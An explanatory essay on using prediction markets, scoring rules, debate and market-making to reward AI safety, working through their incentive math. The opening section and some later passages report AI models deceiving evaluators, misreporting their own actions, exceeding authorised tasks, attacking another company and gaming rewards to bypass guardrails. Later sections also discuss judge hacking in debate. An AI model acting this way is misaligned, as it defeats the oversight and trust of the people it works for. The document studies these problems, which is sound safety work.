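# Prediction Markets, Debate and Market-Making as Incentives for AI Safety

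## What a market or a debate would have to do to reward safety

Prediction markets, debate and market-making are proposed ways of using competition to find out whether an AI system is safe. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, who picks the winner. In market-making, one model predicts the judge's final opinion while another looks for arguments that would move the judge away from that prediction. All three are meant for situations in which whoever knows most about a danger may have little reason to report it honestly, and whoever has to act on the report cannot check it.

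OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off.

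Outsiders had no way to tell whether the bar was set correctly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems in training and results on internal tests. They found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Anonymous sources cannot establish how widespread the worry is, and OpenAI's September decision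 to give up a launch counts against the bleakest reading of it. But outsiders have little except the company's word to tell them whether the next decision will go the same way.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of models saved partway through training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) stresses that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing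 OpenAI.) The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Fuller access would help with the gap in knowledge, but it would not give an engineer a reason to volunteer bad news or the company a reason to act on it.

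### Two links, and who does the earning

A mechanism that rewards safety has to do two things. First, it has to elicit a true safety judgement from whoever has the knowledge. A safety judgement is a statement, often a probability, about whether an AI system or one of its outputs is safe or correct. Second, it has to use that judgement to change what the developer, the company that trains and releases the model, gains or loses by being careful. It can do this through money, such as a fine or a lost contract, or through permission to release the model. The judgement can also feed into the training reward, the number that a training algorithm uses to adjust a model. This changes the model directly, but it changes what the developer gains or loses only to the extent that a safer model is worth more or costs less to make.

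Even an excellent forecast of disaster achieves nothing if the company can read it and carry on. Lawsuits do threaten the developer's payoff, but only over incidents that come to light. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports the attorney general's claim that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company can reduce its exposure to such suits by having fewer incidents or by recording fewer of them.

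Traders, models and companies have different incentives in these schemes, so rewarding one does not automatically motivate another. A trader earns money for correct predictions, including predictions of a catastrophe. A model in training receives reward, which is a signal that makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, not income in the ordinary sense. A company earns revenue and bears costs.

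*AI Safety Research Futarchy* gives a small example, prediction markets for choosing which AI safety projects a research programme called MARS should pursue. One candidate was a "detection game" for working out how best to prompt trusted models to spot sabotage of research. The bets reward traders for forecasting well but give researchers no reward for carrying out the chosen project well. A trader who bets that a project will disappoint makes money if it does.

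The same is true of a release decision, where more is at stake. Someone who foresees that a launch will go badly can profit from the forecast without delaying the launch. A debating model may expose a serious flaw, and the company may release anyway. A fine doesn't affect a model's training reward until the company's engineers decide to change it. Developers may well need outside pressure because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, many of the harms fall on third parties, while delay can lose them market share.

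### Proper scoring rules

In one special case, there is a simple mathematical way to elicit an honest estimate. Suppose a sponsor asks an engineer for the probability that a model will cause a serious incident within six months of release, and she believes it is 20%. The sponsor needs a payment rule that would lead the engineer to report 20%.

If a sponsor pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, she can expect to earn more by misreporting her belief. Suppose she believes the risk of an incident is 20% and reports a probability q. The sponsor pays her q dollars if there is an incident and 1 − q dollars if there is none, so her expected payment is 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q dollars. This is largest when q is zero, so she does best by reporting no risk at all.

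A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting her true probability. The logarithmic score is a standard example. It pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. If her true probability is p, her expected score is

S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below p, negative when q is above p, and zero only when q equals p, so any departure from the honest report lowers what she can expect. For the engineer who believes 20%, the numbers look like this:

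| Her report | Score if an incident happens | Score if none happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.996 | −0.051 | −0.640 |
| 10% | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.545 |
| 20% | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| 40% | −0.916 | −0.511 | −0.592 |

All the scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below one is negative. The sponsor can add a flat fee to make the job worth taking without changing the ranking of the reports.

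If each point is worth $1,000, lowering the report from 20% to 5% costs the engineer about $140 on average, so the rule deters this lie only if she would gain less than that from it. Suppose she owns shares in the company and expects that a report of 20% would delay the launch and cost her $10,000. She would then make more money by lying, even though the scoring rule is still "proper", because its payments don't account for her shares. The sponsor could offset this incentive by paying more per point.

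The rule also rewards accuracy regardless of whether the outcome is safe. A forecaster who is 99% sure of an incident expects a score of −0.056, and so does a forecaster who is 99% sure that there will be none.

A forecast can be scored only if someone observes the outcome. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will ever learn whether an October release would have caused an incident, and forecasts of what that release would have caused cannot be scored. Decision markets, which are sets of prediction markets each conditional on one possible decision, have this problem.

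An ordinary prediction market gives many forecasters a similar incentive without requiring any of them to report a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when an incident occurs sells for 12 cents, a trader who thinks an incident has a 20% chance of occurring expects to gain 8 cents on each contract she buys. Her buying tends to push the price up towards her estimate.

### Games, training rewards and the limits of the judge

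Scoring rules suit questions whose answers eventually become known. Many safety questions, such as whether a long piece of code written by an AI system hides a vulnerability, are never settled or are settled too late. Rewards must then depend on a judge's verdict, in the hope that competing participants will provide the scrutiny that the judge cannot.

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides who wins. Each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning. No result is better for both, so they have nothing to gain from colluding within a single game.

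An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Suppose the judge can reliably compare any two destinations. If Alice opens with a mediocre one, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice's only safe opening is the best destination. The judge then gets the right answer without searching the whole list.

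That conclusion depends on the judge comparing answers soundly. If the judge always prefers a destination with good photographs and no drinking water, the debaters will settle on that one, and this is equally an equilibrium. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. The formal guarantees for debate all depend on conditions like this.

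If models learn such strategies, they do so through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Because human time is expensive, this reward predictor then scores most of the outputs. In the version with AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons, often using a written set of principles. Debate bases the reward on who won instead of which output people prefer, but the algorithm still reinforces whatever earned the reward, deserved or not. Mills writes that more capable models are already better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails when cheating brings a higher score.

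All this would matter less if people could check the outputs themselves. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, but can only judge others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability between AI systems and people widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI in the oversight rather than rely on humans alone.

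The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the problem that debate is meant to solve, in a case where the answer mattered. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The episode doesn't test debate itself, because nobody had rewarded a second model for attacking those analyses.

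### Where the proposals came from

Betting markets were the first of these ideas to be proposed as a policy tool. Around 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives would define the goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to meet them. Traders earn money, and the government binds itself to follow the prices, which supplies the second link.

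Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, while they were at OpenAI. Language models could not yet hold a decent conversation, so the three reasoned from board games and image puzzles. They wanted debaters to be about as strong as models trained with no safety measures, so that the safe method could compete with the unsafe one among developers.

Evan Hubinger proposed market-making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). He started from a trader who can influence the event she is betting on, and who therefore profits most by moving its probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price holds steady despite such traders, it must already reflect anything they could do. Hubinger replaced the event with a judge's opinion and the manipulation with arguments. The two models in his scheme receive only training reward, and the scheme does not affect the developer's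 income.

"Debate market" has no settled meaning in this literature. Hubinger presented market-making as a proposal based on debate, while *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) offers market-making among language models as an alternative to debate. Here the phrase loosely means schemes that reward arguments by how far they move a forecast or a judge. Prediction markets, debate and market-making are still named separately, because a trader with money at stake and a model under training respond to different incentives.

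## Theory of prediction and decision markets on AI safety

Only a few people might know about a hidden flaw in an unreleased model. This is a problem for an ordinary exchange, where every trade needs two people who disagree, and it gets worse if the traders are rational. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains that the "no-trade theorem" implies rational traders who care only about expected profit won't bet against each other at all, since anyone willing to take the other side presumably knows something they don't. A sponsor can get around this by subsidizing an automated market maker, a program that offers to trade with anyone at a quoted price and from which traders as a group can expect to win money.

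### Hanson's market scoring rule

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003), became the standard design for automated market makers. It works as a market maker when many people trade and as an ordinary scoring rule when only one does, so it suits questions that few people can answer. The sponsor publishes a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. When the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of their new report and pays the score of the report they replaced.

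Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours the logarithmic score. Multiply that score by a constant b, and a trader who moves the probability of an incident from r to r′ receives

b ln(r′/r) if the incident happens, and b ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if it does not.

A trader can't change the old report, so she does best by maximising the expected score of the new one. Because the logarithmic score is proper, she does this by reporting her true belief.

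Traders can also use the rule without thinking about scores. The program sells one contract that pays $1 if there is an incident and another that pays $1 if there is none. If traders hold q₁ of the first and q₂ of the second, the program computes

C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a further sliver of the incident contract is

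p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to $1, and buying a contract raises its price.

If b = 100 and the price is 10%, a trader who believes the probability of an incident is 20% can buy about 81.1 incident contracts for $11.78, which raises the price to 20%. She gains $69.31 if the incident happens and loses $11.78 if it doesn't. By her own estimate, her expected profit is 0.2 × 69.31 − 0.8 × 11.78, or about $4.44. It would be $3.54 if she stopped at 15% and only $1.87 if she continued to 30%.

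The sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between, because each trader pays off the previous one. If this market opens at 10%, traders become certain that an incident will happen, and it does, the sponsor loses 100 ln 10, or about $230. If m outcomes start equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b ln m.

Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". A few trades swing the price wildly if b is small and barely move it if b is large. The choice also determines how much traders can earn from their information. With b = $100, the expected profit of $4.44 would not pay for an hour of testing. With b = $100,000, the same correction would earn an expected $4,440, but the sponsor would risk losing $230,000.

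Even then, the rule guarantees honesty only from someone who trades once. A trader who can trade again may bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, then profit from those she misled. Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen and Pennock describe a model in which each trader holds one private clue. If the clues are like separate noisy tests for the same fault, then in the only equilibrium everyone reveals what she knows at her first chance. If the clues are independent, as when one engineer knows whether the model can reach the internet and another knows whether it would misuse the access, immediate honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

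### Contracts on catastrophe

All of this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the trader whatever happens, which is far from true for contracts on an AI disaster. Hanson states the condition explicitly and notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can separate a person's probabilities from the value she puts on money in each outcome.

Suppose a trader puts the probability of disaster at p, and money in the disaster is worth to her only a fraction v of its normal worth, perhaps because there would be little left to buy. At a price of x, a contract gains her 1 − x dollars in the disaster and loses her x dollars otherwise. She is indifferent between buying and selling when pv(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, which gives

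x = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

With p = 10% and v = 0.2, the price is 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If the market price were 10%, the same as her own estimate, she would sell until it fell to about 2%.

A regulator could not simply correct for this, because it can observe neither v nor p. A price of 2.2% fits a trader who thinks the event is 10% likely and has v = 0.2, but it also fits one who thinks it is 31% likely and has v = 0.05. For human extinction, v is zero, so the price is zero however likely extinction is. The price can also be too high. Someone who would lose her savings in a moderate disaster might value a payout at three times the normal rate, and she would pay 25 cents for a contract on an event she considers 10% likely.

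If a disaster is local, traders it doesn't affect could correct the price of contracts on it, but a global disaster would leave no such traders. A sponsor could instead sell contracts on smaller warning events, such as a model breaking into an outside computer system, for which v is close to one. Someone would then have to work out how these events relate to catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that good correlates of uninsurable risks are easy to find. He makes this point against a proposal for punitive damages, but it also applies here.

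### Markets conditional on release

Even an accurate forecast of an incident is not enough to decide whether to release a model. To inform that decision, a sponsor could run two markets on whether a serious incident will occur within a year, one conditional on the company releasing the model and the other on its holding the model back. The exchange refunds all trades in the market whose condition is not met. Hanson's logarithmic rule suits these markets because a bet on an incident given release does not change the estimated probability of release.

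These prices reflect the correlation between releases and incidents, but a regulator needs to know the effect of releasing the model, which can be very different. Suppose outsiders think a model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound model has a 2% chance of causing an incident if released, and a faulty one has a 30% chance. Releasing the model regardless of test results would therefore carry a 16% risk. But the company tests its models first and releases 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 such models, it releases 45 sound ones, which cause 0.9 incidents on average, and 10 faulty ones, which cause 3. That makes 3.9 incidents in 55 releases, so the correct price is about 7%. A regulator who read this 7% as the effect of release and waived the company's tests would be accepting the 16% risk.

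The opposite market has a similar fault. If companies tend to delay after discovering something alarming, traders will expect more incidents after a delay, so the market will make caution look dangerous.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that it holds even if everyone commits to following the prices. Imagine two coins and a market in each. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 a contract for heads, and refunds the other market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). A is the better coin to flip, yet a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back. If they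 discover that it always lands heads, the organiser will flip it and she will win. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and arranged for traders to learn which way B lands a day before the close. Before they learned this, they bid B well above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that decision-market prices are biased and attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and having the decision-maker announce the timing of the decision shortly beforehand, so that people trading then need not worry that later information will affect it. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, he would open a new market at each possible time, with waiting as one of the options. His post *Decision Selection Bias* constructs a case in which the bias reverses the market's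 advice on whether to fire a chief executive, then argues from other correlations that such reversals are rare.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes the claim of rarity. In its example, a market decides whether to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The bull would do slight harm, but traders believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong. They therefore bid up the price of welfare conditional on approval, which gets the bull approved and makes their belief self-confirming. This can happen without any outside secret, because traders have private hunches about the economy that the final price partly reveals. By the same logic, approval of a bold AI release could become a sign that traders think safety is generally going well.

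It is less clear how much this damages the choice itself. A commenter on Dynomight's essay pointed out that a trader can safely overpay only while a refund remains likely. As an option comes close to winning, the trader has to consider how good it is. Prices for unlikely options may therefore be badly wrong even when the top-ranked option is the right one. Dynomight replied that nobody had stated assumptions under which this works out. Hanson's remedies would be hard to apply to AI releases because testing can continue up to launch and the company keeps the results private. The problem of information arriving after the market sets a price but before the company decides is therefore the normal case.

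### Why some decisions would have to be random

A trader who understands cause and effect perfectly may still profit by lying, because the market scores her forecast only for the option the decision maker chooses. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%.

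If the trader only corrects A's price, the manager hires B, the exchange cancels A's market, and the trader earns nothing. If she also dishonestly lowers B's price to 69%, the manager hires A, the worse programmer, and with b = 100 the trader expects to earn $2.16 for her correction. The exchange cancels B's market, so it never scores her false price for B.

Chen and colleagues give every option some chance of being taken and divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the market's favourite with probability 95% and the other candidate with probability 5%. If the 5% candidate gets the job, the exchange multiplies the payments in that market by 20. The honest expert then expects 0.05 × 20 × $2.16 = $2.16 from that market, as before. If she lies about B, she still expects $2.16 from A's market, but she now expects to lose $3.07 on B's, because the manager will sometimes hire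 B and the exchange will then multiply her loss by 20. In general, the chance and its inverse cancel, so her expected earnings no longer depend on which option wins.

They also prove that strict incentives for honesty require the randomness. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option would earn the same on average from any given report, so no payment rule can give each of them a strict reason to report her own view.

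Keeping experts honest this way can be expensive. In the hiring example, an honest expert who moves A from 60% to 70% loses about $575 if the manager draws A and A is late. As the smallest chance of drawing any option shrinks towards zero, the sponsor's worst-case loss grows without limit. In AI, the rule would sometimes hold back a model that traders consider safe, which costs money, and sometimes release one that they consider dangerous. Hudson (2025) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often cannot commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A regulator could limit the lottery to tolerable options, such as release now or release after three more months of testing, but the market would then not produce honest forecasts for options outside that list.

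Scaled payments also matter to the dispute over cause and effect. Dynomight has a theorem that no payment formula can make traders bid their true beliefs, but it assumes that the exchange cancels all bets whenever the price ends below a cutoff, so it doesn't cover a scheme in which every option sometimes goes ahead. According to the essay on the bronze bull, choosing at random 5% of the time removes only 5% of the bias, but that calculation assumes unscaled payments. If payments are scaled by the inverse of each decision's probability, the rare random decisions count for as much as the common ones, and traders no longer need to account for the selection by price.

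### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

The hiring expert lied to get credit for a correction. A single adviser with no correction to make can also have a motive to lie, because the usual scoring rules give higher expected scores for outcomes that are easier to predict. Hudson repeats an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which one action gives a good result half the time and another a quarter of the time. The adviser has no stake in the outcome. If she reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and her expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If she claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, which is worse, but her expected score rises to −0.562 because its result is easier to forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites this result as a reason why market-like schemes are generally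 hard to use for real decisions.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. Hudson considers patients whose risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it. Neither number is an accurate forecast, because predicting 90% leads the hospital to give the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and predicting 20% leads it to withhold the care, which leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, at which the hospital withholds the care and more patients die. A safety forecast that prompts a company to add safeguards has the same structure.

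Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. If all of them are honest, each earns zero whatever the decision-maker does, so nobody gains by steering him towards a predictable option. He judges each action by its most favourable forecast. A forecaster who understates the best action therefore can't make it look worse than it is, as long as one rival reports on it truthfully, and anyone who overstates a bad action scores lower than a rival who is accurate about it. The decision-maker can always take the action he prefers, without ever having to choose at random. However, the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. That might roughly hold for two copies of a model with the same evidence, but not for a company engineer competing with an outsider, since they are consulted because they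 know different things.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, 2014) considers asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities, after aligning her incentives with the decision-maker's. Hudson notes of a related scheme that paying an adviser in proportion to the resulting benefit requires quantifying that benefit. For an AI release, this includes counting the harm to everyone outside the company.

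None of these payment rules addresses traders who can cause the event they bet on. Such traders profit most when the event looks unlikely. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* points out that a contract priced at 1% returns a hundred times the stake to someone who can make the event happen. An engineer holding contracts that pay out if an incident occurs would have a reason to leave a vulnerability unpatched. *What are prediction markets?* recounts the case of the basketball player Jontay Porter, who left a game early so that bets on his own poor performance would win.

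A developer trading on its own safety would more naturally bet against an incident. With b = $100,000, a company that pushes the price of an incident from 10% to 1% makes $9,531 if there is none and loses $230,259 if there is one. This position works like a bond posted against an accident and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it gives an equally good reason to conceal an incident or argue that it didn't count. The sum at stake is also tiny compared with the revenue from a large launch.

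Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo looked for scoring rules that never reward a participant for harming the sponsor. As Chen and Pennock explain, the sponsor has to pay each participant enough in the good outcome to outweigh anything she could win by causing the bad one. The trader who moved the price from 10% to 20% in the first example is $81.09 better off with an incident than without. A bonus of more than $81.09 for an incident-free year would reverse her preference without affecting her honesty, because the bonus doesn't depend on her report. But the sponsor must offer such a bonus to everyone who could do damage, so the cost grows with the number of participants.

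### Questions that never resolve

Chen and Pennock give human extinction as an example of an outcome that no one can measure. For questions that nobody can settle, economists have designed payments that depend on how each person's report compares with other people's.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well her report predicts someone else's. Suppose two reviewers inspect code that has a 30% chance of containing a flaw. Each reviewer notices something wrong in 80% of flawed programs and in 10% of sound ones. A reviewer should estimate a 64% chance that her colleague noticed something if she did herself, and a 16% chance if she didn't. The scheme converts her report into the matching forecast and scores it against her colleague's report. If her colleague reports honestly, she does best by reporting honestly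 too.

The designer must know all of those percentages, and the reviewers must agree on them. There are also dishonest equilibria, including one in which both reviewers always report that the code is clean. Each then earns a logarithmic score of −0.18, which is higher than the average of −0.51 when both are honest. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings later found payments that make honesty the only equilibrium, though the reviewers must still start with the same beliefs.

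Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, works even if the designer does not know those beliefs. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Her information score is positive if her answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted, and her prediction score rewards forecasting the split accurately. If 30% of engineers call a model unsafe when the collective prediction was 15%, those engineers get an information score of ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and the others get ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who sees a danger expects more people to share her view than the rest of the group would predict, so she expects her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. Respondents must still share starting beliefs, expect others to be honest, and not see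 partial results.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report one after another, each seeing the earlier reports. After every report there is a fixed chance that the market stops. It then pays all but the last few forecasters according to how close their reports were to the final one. Each payment is the expected logarithmic score of the forecaster's report, calculated as if the final report were the true probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% should expect a better-informed successor's estimate to average 20% over everything the successor might learn, so 20% is her best report.

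The argument for truthful reporting fails if a forecaster thinks her successors will misread the evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* therefore concludes that these markets need a common prior (the same beliefs before anyone receives private evidence) to be truthful. Specialists in AI risk often disagree about those starting beliefs. A forecaster who expected the next person to be a sceptic would earn more by sounding sceptical.

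Settling an ordinary market at its own last price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, since nothing outside it gives the contract a value. The survey mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications were late. Its prices correctly predicted about 75% of the outcomes, but this did not test settling at the last price, because the traders had expected real results to settle their bets.

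These schemes have one advantage for forecasting catastrophes. They pay out soon, while money still has its normal value, which removes the discount that lowers the market price of a 10% risk to 2%.

### Tying release to a price

A government could use a market price to regulate a developer in two ways. It could forbid release while the estimated probability of a serious incident, given release, is above some threshold, or it could charge a fee equal to that probability multiplied by the expected damage. Both rules would supply the second link, from judgement to the developer's payoff, but they would also give the developer a reason to undermine the first link.

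Suppose the threshold is 10%, the honest price is 20% and the subsidy is b = $1 million. The developer can sell incident contracts until the price falls to 10%. It will lose $693,000 if an incident follows and gain $118,000 if none does, for an average loss of about $44,000. That is a small cost for permission to release if the release is worth $100 million.

Other traders can push the price back up and can expect to collect that $44,000 each time. But the developer could repeat the manipulation more than two thousand times before it cost more than the launch was worth. The outsiders also face a harder problem, which is that the developer knows more about the model than they do. A sudden fall in the price might mean that its engineers have fixed the fault, and traders who believe this will leave the price where it is. Averaging the price over several weeks would make the developer hold it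 down for longer, but traders still wouldn't know whether the fall came from manipulation or a real fix.

A rival that wants to block the release has an easier task. If it drives the price above the threshold, the release doesn't happen and the exchange refunds all bets, so the sabotage costs nothing. Random releases with scaled-up payments would make the sabotage costly, by the same result of Chen and colleagues.

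Random settlement invites abuse if payments aren't scaled up to offset how rarely the markets settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of officials who settle a pair of markets on a government contract only 1% of the time, when they decide the award by coin flip. In the other 99% of cases, they follow the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that props up its own price risks its money in only 0.5% of cases and wins the contract in about 79%, so it could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value and still break even. Multiplying the payments by 200 would restore the average cost of a false price, but honest traders would then need 200 times the collateral to bet against it.

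Fees give the developer a motive to lower the price by any amount, even when it isn't near a threshold. If the expected damage is $1 billion, cutting the price from 20% to 10% saves the developer $100 million. To make that cut unprofitable, the sponsor would have to set the liquidity parameter b at about $2.25 billion, and could lose more than $3 billion in a market that opened at 20%. Even then, lowering the price by one percentage point would cost the developer around $0.7 million on average and save it $10 million. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) treats this as the defining conflict in schemes where the reporter is scored by a proper scoring rule but also has a stake in the decision that the report influences.

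Trout would set developers' indemnity fees from a Bayesian Truth Serum survey that includes the developers. He expects them to under-report risk, so he would raise the survey's payouts or leave out a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Independent experts would make up the vast majority of respondents, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Leaving out a developer's answer removes its direct reason to understate its own risk, but it also lets the developer raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating their risk. This gives developers a motive to lie, though Trout counts it as a useful obstacle to collusion.

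A developer can also influence the price without trading, for instance by lobbying for a narrow definition of "incident" or by releasing only its favourable test results. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines similar attacks on markets that approve proposals by their effect on the price of a digital token, and concludes that such markets still need human reviewers. Barring the developer and its staff from trading would stop the most direct manipulation, but it would also exclude the people whose information Hanson wants in the price before anyone decides.

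## Theory of debate: when honesty wins

In debate, a model earns its reward by winning a judge's verdict, so nobody has to put up money and the question doesn't need an outcome that someone can observe later. But honesty wins only if the judge can check what matters and an honest debater can find the opponent's errors. In most of the theory, the judge is a simple computer program, and the goal is to work out which questions it could settle with the debaters' help.

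### The 2018 protocol

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns arguing before a judge. They may give the same answer, and each debate has a fixed limit on the number of statements. The judge picks a winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Once the models have learned to open with answers they can defend, users need only the opening answer.

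The earlier holiday example assumed a judge who could rank any two destinations. In the full version, the judge needs help to do this. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind after every statement, and the debate ends only when one side can say nothing more that would change it again.

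The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies. The debate follows only one branch, which here leaves out beaches and average temperatures. Irving and colleagues argue that one branch can be enough because strong opponents choose it. If Alice loses on the best line of argument she could find, her loss is evidence that she would have lost on the others too. A debater who switches arguments halfway, say from Alaska to Hawaii, has admitted defeat.

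### What a quick check can settle

One way to measure how much the debaters help the judge is to use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program limited to quick checks, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, this judge can settle only the questions it can work out directly. If a model shows it an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. With an opponent, it can settle claims such as "you have no good reply to this move", because it can accept the claim if the opponent fails to produce a reply. Each further turn adds another layer of move and countermove. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any question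 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She then has to say how many lie in each half. The true counts are four and two, so to reach seven she must lie about at least one of them. She says four and three, and Bob points to the range from 9 to 16. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second range, and she claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob points to 15–16, and she has to name the prime. She names 15, and she loses because the judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3.

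Each round halves the range, so forty rounds would narrow a range of about a trillion numbers to one. The judge would do some addition and test that number. If Alice's count is right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob can never point to a half with a false count.

But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes he can, since both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in principle, the models' abilities rather than the judge's would limit what debate can do.

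### Obfuscated arguments

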